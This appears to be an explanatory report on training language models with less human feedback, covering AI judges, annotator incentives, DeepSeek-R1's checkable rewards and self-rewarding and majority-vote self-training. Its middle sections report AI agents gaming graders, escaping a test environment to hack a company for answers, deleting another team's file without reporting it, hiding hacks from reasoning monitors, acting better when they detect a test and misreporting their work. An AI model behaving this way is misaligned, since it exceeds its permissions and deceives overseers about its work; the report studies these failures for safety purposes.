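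Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the mistakes with the comment and 86.3 per cent without it. In 205 cases, only the version written with the comment fixed the mistake. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions without seeing the comment and chose the corrected one in only 54.6 per cent of these cases. In the rest, it chose the uncorrected version or called a tie. The uncorrected versions contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced its choices.

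With comments from real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer in only 34 per cent of such cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also decided which answers fixed the problem, this time with the comment in view. The 34 per cent figure is less reliable because these decisions matched a human annotator's only slightly better than chance on real conversations, though they matched well on the planted mistakes.

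Models were also worse at judging corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash compared a smaller model's answers, it chose the corrected one 87.7 per cent of the time if it could fix the same mistake unaided, but 72.2 per cent of the time if it needed the comment to do so. A confidence cutoff won't send a case to a person if the judge misses the mistake and is confident in its verdict.

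User comments need filtering too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only those that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about half of them. For example, a user who complains that a pasta recipe isn't vegan hasn't found a mistake if they never asked for a vegan one. But a comment that identifies a specific fault is easier to check than the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

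### Why people may stop checking

Annotators often start from a label suggested by an AI and correct it if necessary. If the suggestions are nearly always right, an annotator can earn almost as much by accepting all of them as by checking them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses how this affects the cost of careful work.

Let p be the probability that the AI's suggestion is wrong, and e the share of its mistakes that the annotator catches. Her label is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e). Suppose checking costs her effort worth e²/2 dollars per item, and she earns R dollars for each correct label. Raising e increases her expected pay at a rate of Rp and her cost at a rate of e, so her best choice is e = Rp.

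If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the developer has to pay the annotator $5 per correct label to make her catch half of the mistakes. The payment rises to $50 at an error rate of 1 per cent and $500 at 0.1 per cent. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated payment rules can't avoid the problem if they depend only on how accurate her labels are. The required payment may rise more slowly, but it still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

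Their solution is for the developer to plant wrong suggestions on a random share ρ of the items and pay a bonus b for correcting each one. The annotator doesn't know which items these are, so she has to check them all. With the same cost of effort, her best choice is e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If 5 per cent of the items contain planted mistakes and the bonus is $10, she catches half of the mistakes, and the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per item.

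The planted mistakes have to look natural, or annotators will learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. The share of planted mistakes that annotators catch also gives the developer a direct estimate of how carefully they check. But the evidence comes from theory and simulations with no human participants, and Yin and colleagues assume that annotators care only about pay and effort.

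Careless checking is a greater danger in audits of the AI's confident labels than in targeted labelling. On DeepMind's 280 difficult sentences, the AI was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, so a rater who copied its verdicts would have been wrong just as often. An auditor who copies the AI's confident labels will almost always be right, and her agreement will make the AI look even more reliable. Hiding the AI's label from auditors makes copying harder, though they could still ask a chatbot.

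## Training on answers a program can check

In some tasks a program can check whether the policy succeeded, so neither a person nor an AI judge has to grade it. The best-known early example is the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It first learned to predict expert moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that it began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

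The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won, so a program can play out any number of games and score every one correctly. Distribution shift doesn't affect the scoring, which stays correct even when the policy starts playing in ways nobody has seen before. Self-play also gives the policy an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so it keeps losing often enough to learn.

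A program can score a game of Go without human judgment, so the only human feedback that AlphaGo Zero gave up was demonstrations. To test how much demonstrations helped, the researchers trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language has no rulebook like that of Go, but a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code on test cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models using rewards from such checks and released them in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both models, and a revised version of the paper appeared in Nature that September.

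The first model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained only to continue text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating written answers, because the researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt told it only to reason first and then answer. Training repeated four steps, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

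1. The policy writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer an accuracy reward if the result is right and a format reward if the reasoning stands between the prescribed markers. The two have equal weight.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the question: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, within limits on how far a single update can go.

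Leaving the format reward aside, suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct, every A is zero and the question has no further effect. The feedback therefore disappears without anyone setting a schedule as the policy masters each question, much like the trainer's praise in MacGlashan and colleagues' model.

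R1-Zero was trained with only a weak version of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the researchers reset the penalty's reference point to the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 26 times over 10,400 steps. A program that compares final answers is as accurate at the end of training as at the start, so the policy could move much further from the starting model than one trained against a learned judge.

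On AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. On the hardest problems in another maths collection, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The model also began to write much longer reasoning and recheck its own steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, though nobody had rewarded them.

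The program graded about 5.3 million answers during this training. At one dollar each, the lowest price Lambert gives for a human preference, human grading would have cost about $5.3 million. Guo and colleagues put the computing cost of the whole run at $202,000, excluding the base model. The policy still got most AIME problems wrong when human feedback ended, which supports the earlier point that the replacement's accuracy matters rather than the policy's skill.

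Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They believe that this training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. People also wrote many of the questions and reference answers, but they only had to write each reference answer once, and a program could then use it to grade any number of attempts.

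R1-Zero's faults were in areas its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training hadn't covered.

### What DeepSeek put back

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek restored some human feedback and a good deal of data that came from people only indirectly. It trained R1 in four stages.

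1. **Readable examples.** R1-Zero answered thousands of questions, and the researchers kept the correct and legible answers. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their edits on further examples, and people checked its work. The base model then learned from the result.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The rewards were those of R1-Zero plus one for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the intended language. Reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 on an English question.
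3. **A larger set of examples.** About 600,000 came from the model's own reasoning, with wrong and messy answers filtered out. Another 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many of these came from the data behind an earlier DeepSeek chat model.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Programs still graded the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored general answers for helpfulness and safety.

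DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table, IF-Eval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for answer length.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
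| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The edited examples made the model far better at following instructions but lowered its mathematics score by 19 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Stage 2 recovered most of the loss and hardly changed the other two scores.

R1 still scored below R1-Zero on some tests. R1-Zero solved 88.1 per cent of problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8 per cent for R1, and answered 75.8 per cent of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward also slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek accepted these losses because people have to read the answers.

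### Preference rewards at the end

In most of the earlier cases, human judgement had the most influence at the beginning and less later. R1 reversed this order. Its first round of reinforcement learning did not use reward models for helpfulness and safety, and its second round used them only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

Guo and colleagues give reward hacking as the reason. When they trained with the helpfulness reward model for longer, its score kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. A few hundred steps were enough to change how the model answered but, in their judgement, too few for it to learn to exploit the reward model. This is a form of early stopping, which Gao and colleagues' curves support, though DeepSeek didn't publish a comparison of different cut-offs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that reasoning skills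 are fragile at first, so it was safer to build them with rule-based rewards and bring in learned preferences once they were secure.

The preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek's own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly from people. It compared 66,000 pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and kept the preferred answers about as long as the rejected ones. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

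The large gain in the last stage therefore comes partly from learning to write answers that AI judges rate highly. On Arena-Hard, another test graded by a language model, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3 had made its comparisons using that test's prompt format. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, provides better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for style.

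DeepSeek relied on people longest for tasks where it had no reliable automatic checker. It left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning data because their correctness is hard to determine. Guo and colleagues say a reliable reward is also hard to build for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, they used human annotation to create examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. Later methods extend automatic grading with rubrics for open-ended answers and with rewards based on the majority vote among a model's own answers, which need no reference answer.

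### The case for leaving human judgement behind

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. A model that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know. Silver and Sutton also think developers have used up most of the human data that could improve the best models in fields such as mathematics and coding.

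Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in RLHF. A rater usually judges a plan before anyone has tried it. If she gives a low score to an unusual plan that would have worked, the policy stops producing it. AlphaGo Zero had no such rater. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

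Outside games and mathematics, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People would still report results, for example by saying whether a cake was good after eating it rather than rating the recipe. Users' feedback could also determine which measurements count towards the reward, and change the mix when it leads to bad behaviour. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own for long periods would leave people fewer opportunities to step in.

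The main objection is that a program can check only a measurable result, which may differ from the real goal. In Go the two are the same, because the goal is to win. An exam result is only a proxy for learning, and a tutor rewarded for it might drill likely questions and neglect the rest of the subject. User feedback could correct this if the user notices, but the reward would then depend on human judgement again. The reach of the AlphaGo Zero approach depends on how many valuable tasks have a measurable result close to the real goal.

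Even mathematics falls short of Go in this respect, because a program that compares final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses is right about a quarter of the time, and the reward strengthens whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. DeepSeek used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions.

Test cases for code also have gaps. DeepSeek took 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish their tests, so it had a language model write the tests. The researchers threw out tests that correct human solutions failed and kept those that exposed flaws in incorrect ones. This selects tests for the mistakes that earlier programmers made, so a policy that makes a different kind of mistake may pass them all.

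### Cheating the grader

These gaps matter more once a model can use a computer. A model that only writes an answer can exploit a weak test, but one with access to files may also be able to edit the test, look up the solution or tamper with the program that records the score.

The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of the task or did something explicitly prohibited. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute had not prompted them to cheat. It used an AI monitor to find the cases, but the monitor misses some, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

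InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. A developer who lets agents share their work therefore can't assume that rejecting an exploit will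 stop agents from cheating.

These studies observed finished models, so they don't show which part of training led the models to cheat. Training with flawed checkers is a plausible cause, because it rewards a successful cheat as much as an honest solution. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

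### When visible cheating falls

One remedy is to have a judge read the model's reasoning and penalise any shortcut it finds there. But the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses an existing small training run to estimate what happens when the grader can see the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

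Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacks at the start, and the number rose in line with those features to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 of the hacks in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. Counting only those hacks would have shown a fall of 10 per cent, while the number of unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Someone who only searched for suspicious words would have been even more reassured.

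In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence, though from only two runs, that showing the grader the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. DeepSeek had its safety reward model score R1's reasoning along with the final answer, which puts similar pressure on the reasoning, though it targeted harmful content, not shortcuts.

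Cheating can also fall because models have improved. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

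| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between the top two models means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't have trained on them. The results suggest that training capable agents doesn't have to lead to cheating.

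However, a private test can still look like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in an environment with an obvious opportunity to do so. The rate fell to 7 per cent after the researcher added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

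This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But peralice's wider benchmark also gives reason for caution. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on that benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, whereas the two models had the same rate on Gray Swan's test. When peralice first skimmed the runs marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its code.

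The detected rate of cheating is the actual rate multiplied by the share of cases that people catch. A rule such as "halve the audits once detected cheating falls below 1 per cent" assumes that this share stays constant. The share will probably fall if training has penalised the model for visible cheating, or if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Fewer audits then lower it further, so the detected rate may fall again and seem to justify another cut.

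A developer therefore needs to measure detection separately. One way is to plant exploits whose use a program can recognise with certainty. Efroni (2026) does this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a set of computer tasks with built-in exploits, because both human inspectors and AI judges can miss reward hacking. If the program finds 40 cheats in 1,000 runs and the usual monitor reports only 20 of them, the monitor is catching half, so the developer should double its counts on other tasks. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted exploits resemble the ones the model finds for itself, and the estimate fails if the model recognises that an exploit was planted.

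Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper behind the standard RLHF loop, warned more broadly in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training is good at raising whatever people can measure, but the measure can diverge from the goal. For example, a system might lower the number of reported crimes without preventing any. In November 2026 he repeated the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. The tests of current models show that some already exploit the difference between scoring well and helping.

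## Models that grade themselves

A program can check an answer only if somebody has supplied the right answer or a test for it. In self-training, a model learns from outputs or scores it produced itself, so developers need only the questions, and sometimes a model writes those too. No person or outside checker evaluates the model's answers during the training loop.

### Self-rewarding language models

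In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and score them. They started with Llama 2 70B, which had only learned to continue text, and took their human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with ranked replies.

1. The developers train the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model wrote the scores in these examples, and the developers kept only those that matched how people had ranked the answers.
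2. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
3. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
4. The same model scores each answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the developers take the average.
5. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal. The developers train the model on these pairs with DPO.
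6. The new model goes back to step 2.

Step 1 produces the round 1 model, and each pass through the loop produces the next model. GPT-4 judged the wins in the table, and the last column shows how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers only | – | – | 65.1% |
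| Round 1 (answers and scoring examples) | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Round 2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Round 3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The round 3 model did better than Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which won 13.9 per cent of the time after training on more than a million human comparisons. But its answers were more than twice as long as in round 1, and the win rates are not corrected for AI judges' tendency to favour long answers. Human judges also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the judges were the researchers themselves.

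Most of the improvement in judging came from the human-checked scoring examples, which raised agreement with people by 13.6 percentage points (last column). Two rounds of self-training added only 3.0. The self-training also relied on Claude 2, which compared saved versions of the model to decide when each round should stop, and on the Llama 2 chat model, which generated the prompts.

Mathematics hardly benefited, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.3 per cent in round 1 to 57.7 per cent in round 3. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

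### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds and expected the gains to level off eventually. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests one reason they would. The loop trains the model to write better answers but not to judge them, so its answers may become too good for it to judge reliably.

In Meta-Rewarding, the model answers prompts, scores each answer 11 times, and then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own judgements and picking the more accurate one. The developers train the model on these choices as well as on the preferences between answers.

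To stop the answers from growing longer, they also changed how they choose preference pairs. The preferred answer is now the shortest of those with scores near the top. For example, if the scores for a prompt range from 2 to 5 and the top tier covers 40 per cent of that range, a short answer that scores 3.8 beats a long one that scores 5. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout.

The researchers ran four rounds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with and without the meta-judge. The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

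| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The model kept improving in round 4 with the meta-judge but barely improved without it. On a second benchmark, however, the gap between the two versions after four rounds was within the margin of error.

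The judge soon began to inflate its scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent a round later. The average score for the same kind of answer rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The developers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

When a judge gives nearly every answer full marks, its scores no longer separate good answers from better ones. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, feedback on a question disappeared once the model answered it correctly every time. When a model grades itself, feedback can disappear while the answers are still flawed, because the judge has become more lenient. A developer who planned to end human checks at an average score of 4.5 would then end them because of that leniency rather than because the answers were good enough.

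### Rewarding the most common answer

For questions with a short final answer, a model can grade itself by voting. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Attempts that matched it earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers.

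Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model is right 60 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 30 per cent of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 51 per cent. If it answers each question often enough, its most common answer will be right on the first 70 and wrong on the other 30. Training it to give its most common answer therefore raises its accuracy to 70 per cent, but also teaches it to get the other 30 wrong every time.

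He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how this happens. If p is the probability of the majority answer, training fully on one vote changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), whether or not it is correct. With β = 1, the example develops like this:

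| Votes trained on | Accuracy on the 70 questions | Accuracy on the 30 questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| 1 | 80% | 14% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 5% | 66% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 68% |

Real training moves the model only part of the way toward the majority answer after each vote, but He and colleagues prove that it still ends at that answer as long as the majority stays the same. A developer who looks only at the overall figure would see steady improvement. The damage is also hard to undo, because a model that almost never gives the right answer is unlikely to be rewarded for it later.

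TTRL brought large gains in maths. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on a broader set of maths problems. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. Gains were also smaller on harder problems. A smaller model, trained on each difficulty level separately, improved by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

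On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and of ten attempts three give 8, one gives 12 and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 8, but the six scattered answers still correctly get zero. Zuo and colleagues argue that this lets training work even when the vote is wrong, but the argument seems weaker than the 92 per cent suggests. In the example, only 8 earns a reward, so training still makes a wrong answer more likely. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the vote was right about three times as often as a single attempt.

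Voting on separate questions can't explain some results. On one set of competition problems, the trained model's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote, probably because practice on one question affects others. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of a vote, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong, on 22 of them. But when they trained it on problems where the reward mostly went to its own mistakes, it still learned to solve two problems it had not practised.

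### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same majority reward to train a model for longer on larger sets of problems. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, with 17,398 problems, it at first improved as fast as the model trained with answers and reached about 75 per cent of that model's final performance. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

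The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, because if every attempt ends in "12", every attempt matches the majority answer and gets the full reward.

Researchers could detect the collapse without labels, because the reward the model gave itself and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped suddenly. But both jumps came at the same time as the fall in accuracy, so they were more useful as a signal to return to an earlier version than as a way to predict the collapse. The signs may not always be so clear. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting degraded more gradually, with the reward still rising as accuracy fell.

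He et al. compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. All of them led to early gains followed by decline, but the form of the decline depended on the reward. One reward was the total probability of the answer, which favours short answers because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer gets 0.35 and a 100-word answer gets 0.00003. Two others rewarded certainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

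The number of problems mattered more. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable for all 600 steps of training, while with 512 or more it consistently began to hack the reward. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem. All its attempts then earn the same reward, so training no longer changes it. On a large set, the model keeps reaching problems where its answers differ, and it can easily make them match by giving one answer to every problem.

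Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to make training on a large set more stable. One was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without labels by taking those on which the model's answers agreed most. This prevented reward hacking over three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set.

The other was to let the original model vote once on every problem and keep those answers as fixed labels. This performed about as well as continually updating the votes, and training was much more stable. Frozen reward models failed badly in the Atari experiments, but a list of fixed answers is much harder to exploit. The policy can still learn the wrong answers on the list, but it can't earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every question.

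Developers can also reward the model for rare answers to keep it from collapsing to a single answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong the pressure towards variety has to be. In a simplified model with ten possible answers, the strength needed to prevent collapse is 0.10 when all answers are equally likely and 0.28 once one answer has half the probability, so acting early takes less pressure. They also prove that pressure which treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the model's attempts but can't overturn a wrong majority. In their test on maths problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse but lowered the accuracy of single attempts.

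### A few true answers

A small set of problems with known correct answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of their largest training set, about 174 problems, and checked the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on several competition tests, so stopping at that point kept almost all of the gain. This small audit set was enough because the collapse affected all kinds of problem at once.

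*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule estimates how much the model can still learn from each round of self-training and ends training once this estimate stays below a threshold for two rounds in a row. Superficial changes to the data did not change when training stopped. Such a rule can detect that the model has stopped learning, but not whether what it learned is true.

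*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit by separating two sources of error in a vote. The first is chance, which more attempts would reduce. In the 100-question example, a vote of 64 attempts would pick the wrong answer about one time in 20 on the questions where the model is right 60 per cent of the time. The second is that the model's most common answer may be wrong, as on the remaining 30 questions. More attempts only make that majority clearer, and the researchers conclude that this error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

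A program can provide that supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking the attempts with a tool can correct this. When no such tool exists, people have to supply some of the answers.

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a few labelled problems can help training. Simply adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones, and rewarding the model for confidence on the unlabelled ones, raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The model could learn from the labels which answers to the labelled problems were right, but the labels did not affect what it learned from the unlabelled ones.

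TraPO uses the labelled problems to decide which unlabelled ones to trust. Training starts on the labelled problems alone. The researchers track over time the share of correct attempts at each labelled problem and the share of attempts at each unlabelled problem that agree with the majority. They then train only on unlabelled problems whose curve resembles the average labelled one. If the average labelled curve is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, an unlabelled problem with the curve 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999, and one with the curve 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 has a similarity of 0.71.

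A model trained with TraPO on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems averaged 42.6 per cent accuracy on six maths tests. The best method without labels reached 38.3 per cent using 45,000 problems. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO did better than ordinary training on 45,000 labelled ones. *DE-Venus* (2026) also reports that the best method with labels for 10 per cent of the problems outperformed training with all the labels.

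The selection can still go wrong, since agreement also rises when a model becomes more certain of a mistake. TraPO relies on these mistakes producing different curves from problems the model is learning to solve. *GeoMin* (2026) argues that the filter also excludes useful problems, because individual curves fluctuate too much. These methods take the labelled problems as given, whereas *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) looks for the problems on which a true answer would help most.

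### Labels that fit together

Self-training can also replace the human labels behind a reward model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has some concept of what people call true or helpful. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It gives each possible set of labels D a score,

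U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). If the model gives each label in a set of four a probability of 0.9, P(D) is −0.4, which is higher than the −2.0 for a set where it gives each label 0.6.

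The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the method picks an item, assigns it the model's most likely label given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. When the researchers removed the check for contradictions, the method nearly always gave every pair of chatbot answers the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict from one another.

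They then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared these models' accuracy on new examples with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising false claims | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
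| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

In the third task, the human training labels came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority verdict of four people. The result therefore shows that the model's own labels were a better guide to the majority verdict than one person's choices were. It doesn't show that the model judged better than people as a group. The blog task, by contrast, has a known answer, which people got right only 60 per cent of the time.

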